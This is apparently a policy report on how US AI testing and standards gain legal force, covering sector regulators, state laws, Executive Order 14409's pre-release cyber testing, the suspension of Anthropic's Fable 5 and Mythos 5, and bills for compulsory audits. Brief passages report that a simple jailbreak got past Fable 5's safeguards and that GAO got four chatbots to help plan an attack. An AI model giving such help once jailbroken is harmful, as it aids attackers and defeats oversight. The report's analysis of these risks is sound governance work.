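Adan and colleagues argue that membership alone isn't enough. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented run in any of them, so the difference isn't simply between rich and poor countries. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend giving participants direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of the work. This would cost more and probably produce more mistakes at first, but an institute that only translates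 and marks answers won't learn to run a test by itself.

China is the hardest case. Its government could use shared results to find weaknesses in American models, and American officials would have good reason to doubt an unflattering test of a Chinese model if a Chinese state institute had helped to design it. But people worldwide use Chinese open-weight models, and the centre can usually test them only after release, so a common method would make the developers' own pre-release tests, such as Z.ai's of GLM-5.3, more useful to everyone else.

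Rivals have shared testing methods before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear explosions to compare ways of checking compliance with a treaty, and neither side had to explain how its bombs worked. A comparable AI exercise could use public models and harmless tasks, as the network's first exercise did.

The right number of partners depends on what they share. Methods and harmless test sets can be shared with almost any country that has competent testers, including China, but only a few close allies should have access to unreleased models and secure facilities. Section 111 would apply the same conditions to all of this work. Congress could improve it by requiring export controls and research security only from countries that want access to unreleased models or classified tests.

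## How does a voluntary practice become a regulator's requirement?

A test method that ten governments support may still not bind any company. It gains force when someone with legal power uses it, such as a regulator, a government buyer, a state legislature or a judge. A company that ignores the method might face a fine, a slower application or no penalty, depending on how they use it.

### Writing a standard into a rule

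The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a regulation names a standard and makes it compulsory. For example, a private association wrote the Life Safety Code, a set of fire-safety requirements, and the federal agency that runs Medicare put it into its regulations. A hospital that ignores the code can now lose its Medicare payments.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, in both regulation and purchasing, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's guidance on this duty (OMB, 2016), defines "impractical" broadly. An agency may reject a standard that doesn't meet its needs or is less useful than another. But an agency that uses a government-only standard instead must send OMB its reasons through NIST.

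A standard qualifies for this preference only if the body that wrote it was open to interested parties, balanced their interests, followed due process, heard appeals and reached general agreement. The centre's draft guideline on benchmarks, AI 800-2, doesn't qualify, because the centre decides what goes into it. A regulator could still adopt it, since agencies may use other suitable documents where no consensus standard exists. But if an international body published a suitable standard on the same subject, the preference would apply to that standard instead. NIST therefore has a good reason to hand its drafts to standards bodies, even though they are slow.

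Incorporation by reference suits fire safety better than AI. A rule usually names one edition of a standard, and moving to a newer edition takes another rulemaking. Medicare adopted the 2012 edition of the Life Safety Code in 2016 and was still using it in 2025. A fire code of that age is still useful, but a chatbot test would probably become outdated much sooner, since ChatGPT itself is only four years old.

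OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open. For example, a limit on how many tumours a diagnostic tool may miss would outlast a rule on how to build the tool. Agencies can usually scrutinise test methods less than standards that involve more subjective judgements. This lighter scrutiny favours the centre's documents, which mostly explain how to measure something and leave others to decide what result is good enough.

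### Accepting a standard as one way to comply

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually makes a standard useful without making it compulsory. It keeps a database of recognised standards for medical devices. A manufacturer that meets one can send FDA a declaration of conformity, which may replace some of the test documents in its application. FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* says conformance is voluntary unless a regulation incorporates the standard. In guidance that has since been replaced, FDA (2007) called conformance "strictly voluntary" and let manufacturers address the same issues in other ways.

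Anyone may ask FDA to recognise a standard, and FDA aims to answer within 60 days. It may recognise all of the standard, part of it or none. FDA's recognition programme covers documents from standards bodies, so one of those bodies would probably have to adopt a NIST guideline before FDA could recognise it.

FDA has already recognised documents about AI. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI, 2023) reports that its 2022 guidance on managing the risks of machine learning in devices was the first that FDA recognised. In February 2026 FDA also recognised AAMI's CR515, on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices. CR515 is a "consensus report", which AAMI can produce quickly because it needs less review than a full standard. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser, told Arnett that the report leaves unclear how its advice fits into manufacturers' existing design controls.

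Henry also warned manufacturers not to take "optional" too literally. He has seen FDA staff copy text from recognised standards into inspection findings and deficiency letters, which tell applicants what is wrong with their submissions. This is one adviser's experience, but it is plausible. A reviewer with a recognised list of risks will probably ask about them, and a company waiting to sell its device will usually find it quicker to answer than to argue.

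### What bank examiners expect

Bank regulators send examiners to inspect banks and can press them to change their practices, so even guidance with no legal force can have a large effect. From 2011 the main guidance on models was SR 11-7, which covered the risks of relying on calculations such as predictions of who will repay a loan. Large banks set up teams to check their models independently, even though SR 11-7 wasn't a regulation.

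On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*. The guidance that looked most relevant to a bank's customer chatbot therefore didn't cover it. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) wrote that regulators had signalled the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance. Banks were still responsible for the risks.

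One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled the gap on 4 November. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers uses such as lending and fraud detection, and has sections on human control, outside suppliers, testing and independent challenge. Its illustrative risk tiers let examiners look harder at some uses than at others.

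Newsroom America reported that the framework is a resource for examiners, not a new set of expectations for banks. In practice the difference may be small, because banks will prepare answers to the questions they know examiners will ask. Similarly, state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

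An expectation also has less effect if examiners can't easily act on it. In October the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked federal regulators to scrap new policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she warned the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

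### Requiring it in government contracts

A government buyer can make a NIST guideline binding on its suppliers without regulating a whole industry. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists security measures for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. NIST can't enforce it, but the Department of War has required its contractors to follow it for years.

A company that signs such a contract and ignores the measures can pay heavily. In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had broken the cybersecurity terms of Army and Air Force contracts. It had given itself a compliance score of 104 out of 110, but a consultant later put the score at -142.

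An agency could write AI 800-2 into a contract for an AI model in the same way. It would also have to name the task and the lowest acceptable score, because the guideline explains how to run a benchmark but sets no pass mark. The contract would bind only the seller, though a company that improves a model for the government will probably sell the same version to everyone else.

### One test in two sectors

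Suppose a standards body publishes a robustness test, which measures how well an AI system works when its inputs are worse than usual. To test a tool that detects collapsed lungs, the tester uses 200 X-rays of patients who have the condition. The tool finds 184 cases on clear images and 176 after the tester blurs them, so its detection rate falls from 92% to 88%. The standard allows a fall of up to 5 percentage points, so the tool passes.

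If FDA recognises the test, the manufacturer can declare conformity and submit less paperwork. A competitor that thinks artificial blur is a poor substitute for real hospitals with old scanners could skip the test and give FDA a study of its tool at five hospitals instead. FDA might ask for more evidence, but it couldn't reject the device just because the competitor had used another method. Both companies still have to satisfy FDA before they sell a device that needs its clearance or approval.

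A similar test could check software that advises electricity operators on how to reroute power. The tester would corrupt 5% of the sensor readings and see whether the advice still kept every line within its safe limit. No federal agency has to approve this kind of software before an operator uses it, so publishing the test would not oblige anyone to run it.

The test would bind operators only if it became part of a mandatory reliability standard. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) would draft the standard and put it to an industry vote. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) would then approve it or send it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but can't write the standard itself. Once the standard was approved, the operators it covers would have to run the test or risk penalties that can exceed $1 million a day. They couldn't substitute their own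 study unless the standard allowed it.

Circular A-119 doesn't cover independent commissions such as FERC where Congress has given them separate rules on standards, as it did for grid reliability in 2005. NERC's standards had been voluntary until then, and investigators found that companies had broken several of them before the August 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people. FERC approved the first 83 mandatory standards in 2007.

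Some current standards affect AI software without mentioning it. Operators of the most important control systems have to test changes before installing them. These tests check that the security controls still work, so a program could pass and still give bad advice about rerouting power.

### What sector regulators ask of AI now

Most of the duties that apply to AI in these five sectors come from older rules about devices, banks, power systems, aircraft and cars.

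| Sector | What companies have to do | Role of standards |
|---|---|---|
| Health (FDA) | Satisfy FDA before selling many kinds of device | Recognised standards are optional |
| Banking (OCC and others) | Control the risks of AI and answer examiners' questions | Guidance shapes what examiners ask |
| Electricity (FERC and NERC) | Meet reliability standards, whatever software they use | Compulsory once FERC approves them |
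| Aviation (Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) | Get approval for software that aircraft depend on | FAA accepts an industry standard as one way to comply |
| Roads (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA) | Certify their own cars, report certain crashes and recall defective vehicles | Federal vehicle standards are compulsory |

FDA is doing the most to adapt its rules to generative AI. On 18 August, FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risk of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its broader guidance on AI in device software has been a draft since January 2025. FDA put the final version on its B-list of planned documents, which it will work on if resources allow. AI is among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*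 (Taylor, 2026).

FDA's legal authority is less secure over devices that do the work of a doctor, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question it. States license doctors and FDA regulates products, so a program that diagnoses and prescribes doesn't clearly belong under either system.

The FAA accepts an industry standard, DO-178C, as one way to show that aircraft software is safe. Engineers who follow it trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. They can't do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA proposed to start with lower-risk uses of AI and to treat systems that stop learning before installation differently from those that continue to learn in service.

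NHTSA relies more on finding defects after cars are on the road. Its safety standards were designed for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not for judging how well software drives. But the agency can act against dangerous software as a defect. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software after one dragged a pedestrian.

These regulators cite NIST most clearly on cybersecurity. FDA's guidance on device security and NHTSA's on cars both draw on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which dates from 2014. The centre's guidelines on AI testing haven't had time to become as widely accepted.

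### State laws that refer to NIST

States can also reward companies for following NIST's frameworks. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. Several legislatures later applied the same idea to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 on finding and controlling the risks of AI systems.

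Colorado's version was the best known, but it never took effect. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to use reasonable care when AI helped them make important decisions about people. They could have shown reasonable care by running a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the act was due to start.

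The new law drops the risk-management duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about, for example, a job or a loan. They will also have to explain any decision that goes against someone and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The duty of reasonable care has been removed, and so have the special defences, which companies need much less without that duty (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

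The Texas law took effect in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026), but lawyers disagree about how much protection it gives. Greenberg Traurig interprets it as protecting any company that substantially complies with NIST's framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon says in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* that the protection applies only if the company discovers the violation itself.

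The wording favours the narrower interpretation. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a company isn't liable if it "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, following state guidelines or an internal review. Only the internal review depends on following NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. A company that finds a violation by red-teaming could therefore be protected without following NIST, while one that follows NIST fully but first hears of its violation from the attorney general would probably get no protection.

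The protection also matters less than it seems, because most of the Texas prohibitions cover intentional misuse, such as building a system to encourage suicide, and the law already presumes that companies used reasonable care. Companies still have some reason to look for their own mistakes, since a violation they can't cure costs between $80,000 and $200,000.

Texas refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, which avoids the problem of the 2012 fire code but also lets NIST change a condition in Texas law without a vote in Texas. That power could become political. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework.

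Montana imposes a duty instead of offering a defence. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk policy, taking into account NIST's framework or another recognised one. A plan written under federal requirements also counts. Oddly, the duty applies after the system is running. The law also names an international standard, "ISO/IEC 4200", probably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.

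Laws like Colorado's original act now seem less likely to spread. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in their 2026 sessions, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), but they moved from broad laws towards rules for particular products and uses. Engine represents start-ups, which complain that the rules differ from state to state.

### Reasonable care in court

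A judge or jury can give a voluntary standard some force after someone gets hurt. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side may use an industry standard as evidence. The defendant's case is stronger if they followed the standard and weaker if they ignored it, but neither fact usually settles the case.

The classic American decision on common practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found these owners at fault, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

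A hospital whose AI tool misread a scan could therefore have to explain why it hadn't run a test that NIST had published for free. It might reply that other hospitals didn't run the test either, but after *The T.J. Hooper* that may not be enough. It would have a better answer if the test was only a draft or didn't suit medical images.

### The White House position of March 2026

The Trump administration wants to keep regulation with the sector agencies. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and rely instead on existing regulators with subject expertise and on "industry-led standards". *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) says that for healthcare this means continued reliance on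 agencies such as FDA and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. CSET points out that the framework isn't binding and doesn't specify how the sector approach should work.

There is a good case for this policy because the danger of an AI system depends heavily on its use. The same model might recommend films in one product and drug doses in another. FDA already knows how to judge a dosing error, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn how or end up arguing with FDA about who was in charge.

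The policy works less well for general-purpose models. Suppose a new model invents facts more often than the previous version. A hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, a bank to answer customers and a power company to draft repair instructions. Each regulator may see a few mistakes in its own sector, but none is responsible for the model itself. If the model helps someone attack a computer network, there may be no sector regulator involved.

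The White House would also stop states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that such development is inherently interstate. If Congress did that without creating a federal body, it would leave a gap in the law on general-purpose models. CSET notes that frontier risks aren't a major focus of the framework. The main provision on them asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the risks. Several bills would go further and put duties on frontier developers.

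Critics of the sector approach also argue that regulators lack people who can test AI. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence about how many testers regulators have. The health department announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it promised to spare device reviewers and inspectors. The announcement doesn't show how many people at FDA can evaluate a language model. It is easier to see how the sector approach would duplicate work. If ten regulators each hired ten specialists, they would need 100 people from a field where companies pay very well, and many of them would be building much the same tests.

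### What a shared centre could add

A shared centre is the obvious way to reduce duplication, and S. 3952 would have the proposed centre help other agencies with their evaluations. Crossan and colleagues report that Maria Cantwell, one of the bill's lead sponsors, responded to the White House framework by arguing for standards, testing and public investment in infrastructure.

NIST has tested face recognition programs since 2000. Developers submit their programs voluntarily, and NIST publishes each program's error rates under the developer's name. Police forces and border agencies can then compare products without building their own laboratories. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs from 99 developers and found that many made more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others.

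The centre could test general-purpose models for weaknesses that matter in every sector, such as agent hijacking and inconsistent answers. The FDA would still decide how many missed tumours are too many, and bank regulators would decide which mistakes in loan decisions are unacceptable. This division makes sense because measuring a problem and choosing an acceptable level of risk require different knowledge.

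The bills' rules on shared data would limit how much the centre could help regulators, because a regulator either couldn't see a developer's confidential material or couldn't use it to regulate that developer. The centre could still teach FDA how to run a test, and FDA could then use its own powers to ask the device maker for results. No regulator has such powers over many uses of general-purpose models, and gaining expertise from the centre wouldn't change that.

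### Are companies more open with an agency that can't punish them?

A developer may be more willing to report a serious flaw to NIST than to an agency that can fine it or delay its product. Its lawyers would probably advise it to tell a regulator only what the law requires.

Aviation is the best test of this idea. In 1975 the FAA started a programme for pilots to report mistakes and near-accidents. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA could suspend their licences. Within months the FAA arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports and remove the names. NASA's system opened in 1976 and has since collected about two million reports.

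This is good evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using a non-regulator. The FAA also promised not to punish most unintentional violations if pilots reported them within ten days, and that promise may have mattered more than NASA's involvement. In a later programme, FAA staff sit on the committees that review airline employees' reports, and employees still report their mistakes because they get similar protection. A regulator can apparently win people's trust if it credibly limits what it will do with what they report.

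Mandatory reporting doesn't guarantee honesty either. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. After the 2023 accident, Cruise left out of its reports that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty. But NHTSA could investigate and punish the omission, whereas a centre that relied on voluntary reporting might never have received a report.

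Voluntary testing has the same weakness even where it attracts many companies. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police at the time, didn't submit its program for NIST's 2019 study. The companies that took part could expect a good result to help their sales, so the high turnout doesn't show that they would have as readily disclosed flaws only they knew about.

The centre's record is encouraging, since developers have let it test models with weaker safeguards and look for serious security flaws. They might have been less willing if it could fine them. But they also gain free expert testing and good relations with the government, and nobody has offered the same models to a comparable regulator. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, so a developer can't assume that its information will never reach an office with legal powers.

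The promise about how reports will be used therefore seems to matter more than the centre's lack of power. The House committee's ban on regulatory use resembles the FAA's promise to pilots but has fewer exceptions. NASA's system doesn't protect reports of accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still act on violations it discovers by other means. Congress could write similar exceptions into the AI bills, so that a company could safely report a flaw, but the report wouldn't protect it after the flaw had hurt someone.

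## Is voluntary testing of the most capable models still voluntary?

No sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model itself. For the most capable models, the closest thing to a federal check is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to let the government test some models before release and states that it creates no licence requirement. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request.

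### Section 3 of the order

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. A leaked draft of the order from May would have given the government 90 days to review such a model, according to PPC Land. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). After the industry objected, the final version shortened the review period to 30 days.

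Section 3 gave the Treasury, the War Department (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA's director and White House officials.

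Coverage depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses but ordinary at hacking would not be covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their model meets the secret criteria, and that the public can't comment on them as it could on the centre's draft guidelines. The good reasons for keeping the test tasks secret apply less strongly to a general description of the threshold.

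The agencies' second job was to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government has access for up to 30 days before the model goes to those partners, so the public release may come later still. Because 30 days is only a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be within the order.

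Suppose a company wants to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. It asks the NSA about the model in January, learns that the model is covered, and gives the government access from 30 January. On 20 February the testers find that the model can break into hospital networks. Section 3 sets no pass mark, doesn't require the company to fix anything, and gives nobody the power to delay the release.

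The Federal Register text also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limit applies only to section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, including its power to control exports.

NIST has a small role. The agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, on the design of the benchmark and the framework. NIST isn't among the offices that the NSA's director consults about a particular model, and the order doesn't mention the centre. The centre's agreements with developers also allow testing before release, so a company could volunteer the same model for two government tests. It is unclear whether the result of one would count for the other.

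The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if its developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give hackers a new target. The order provides no new money for the scheme.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

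Anthropic released Fable 5, a more restricted relative of Mythos 5, on 9 June. When a user asked Fable 5 something too dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. This is normal in export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. Anthropic couldn't quickly check the nationality of every customer, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, who were still legally allowed to use them. The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

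The legal theory was new and could apply broadly. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explained in Lawfare that export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Software for cyberattacks can be a controlled item, so a chatbot's answer about how to build it could also be a controlled export. He doubted whether worries about certain kinds of answer justified cutting off all foreigners. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his wider complaint that the government has enormous power over these models and no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

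The government's reasons are still in dispute. According to News Times (2026), Anthropic said it had received no detailed written justification, only oral evidence that a fairly simple jailbreak could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspects that the administration was using the law against a company it had been feuding with over military uses of Claude.

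A jailbreak alone would be a poor reason, because hardly any model could meet that standard. GAO's investigators got all four of the chatbots they tested to help plan an attack. A workable rule would also have to take into account how much harm a jailbroken model could do, and how much of that harm people could not already do with models on sale. The Commerce Department may have made that comparison for Fable 5, but outsiders cannot check it.

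### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch about 12 days later. OpenAI said it didn't believe this sort of access process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

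The industry had wondered for two weeks whether the government had singled out Anthropic, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the episode as the answer. The episode does weaken the theory that a feud explains everything, but OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own.

Both episodes also came before the voluntary framework existed, since the agencies had until 1 August to write it, so they are poor evidence of how it works. They did show developers that the government would act outside the framework.

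### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, quotes a White House official who said the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objected to the framework's secrecy the next day, and the administration still hadn't published it by mid-October.

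The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This makes practical sense, because the government can't get 30 days with a Chinese model if its developer won't cooperate. But leaving them out also means that the NSA might spend a month testing an American model while a Chinese model with similar skills is already free to download. Export controls wouldn't help much, since they generally don't cover information that is already public.

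### The self-policing pact of September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed a different kind of voluntary arrangement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

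The accord had no dates at first. At a meeting with the White House's AI task force in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor under contract |
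| 31 December 2026 | A timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

These promises are modest. A company can meet the auditor deadline just by hiring one, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The internal standards come a month after the auditor, so the auditor will start work before knowing what to check the company against. Each company also writes its own standards, so two clean audits could mean different things. Microsoft, which has agreed to let the centre test its models, isn't one of the six companies.

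Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord could still make it harder for them to stop. A board committee that receives a bad written report has a reason to act on it, if only because the report might later come up in a lawsuit.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. The open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had temporarily lost early access to American models at the administration's request.

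Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, makes this argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now does what a licensing authority does. It sets the standard a model has to meet, helps decide who gets early access, and in practice decides when the model is released to the public. In his account, OpenAI's consent in June was hardly free, because Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier had shown it what might happen if it refused.

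He worries most about the lack of public rules. Without them, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. He has no evidence that it has done either. He does not oppose a power to stop models, and he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant such a power temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

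Some people on the other side of politics agree with the label. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system involuntary preapproval on the day OpenAI announced its limited release. The newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that the order would have drifted in this direction even without any threat. Early access is valuable, and the government helps choose who gets it. A developer must also take part to find out whether its model is covered.

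There are good arguments against calling this licensing, and the first is legal. J. Benton Heath wrote in Just Security on 8 June that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop it if it tried. The export action four days later relied on an existing statute, so it doesn't refute him, but it shows that the government had another way to get a similar result. His point still matters to a company that releases a model without asking anyone. That company breaks no rule in the order, whereas someone who practises medicine without a licence commits an offence even if no patient is harmed.

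The evidence is also thin. It consists of two interventions in one month, when officials had no framework to follow and may have been improvising in response to a sudden jump in hacking ability. The framework could even turn out to be unimportant if companies find that they can ignore it without consequences.

"Licensing" is therefore legally inaccurate, but it describes fairly well how things look to an American company with a closed model near the threshold. Such a company would be reckless to launch without talking to the government first. In some respects it is worse off than an applicant for a real licence, who can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the same problem as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

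### Bills that would make testing or audits compulsory

Several proposals in Congress would replace this uncertainty with open legal duties. The table compares them with the order.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | What triggers it | What happens if it goes badly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | The developer volunteers a model above a secret cyber threshold | Not stated | In force; framework unpublished |
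| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Computing power used in training | Fines and a ban on release for developers that don't take part | No vote scheduled in mid-September |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed private verifiers | The developer's size and type of model | The verifier finds that the company isn't complying | Discussion draft; FRONTIER grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The developer's size and type of model | Government could block the model | Introduced in July, since revised |
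| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | A planned release of an advanced model | No approval, so no release | New in December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Internal use or release | Commerce Secretary could block the model | Discussion draft |

**Hawley and Blumenthal.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would apply to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A common estimate of the training operations is

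$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold. Developers can calculate this before they start, which is a great advantage over the NSA's secret test. But as training methods improve, a company can get the same abilities from less computing and stay below the line.

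As introduced, the bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part, but it wouldn't automatically block a model that did badly in the tests. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill, on Kennedy's "kill switch" bill or on Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

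The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would also have put the centre into law because it included the text of the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). ArcaMax reported that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing frontier risks. Government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would have checked whether developers met their duties.

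Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft exempted frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less, while state laws set no revenue minimum for their basic duties. Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale could have built a very capable model and been exempt from the federal rules. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

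Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers' duties would vary with their size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The government could suspend a model's development or deployment. The July version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

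Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is still talking to her but hasn't formally joined the bill. The change on state laws may have lost the bill its Republican support, though the talks could restore some of it.

Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing.

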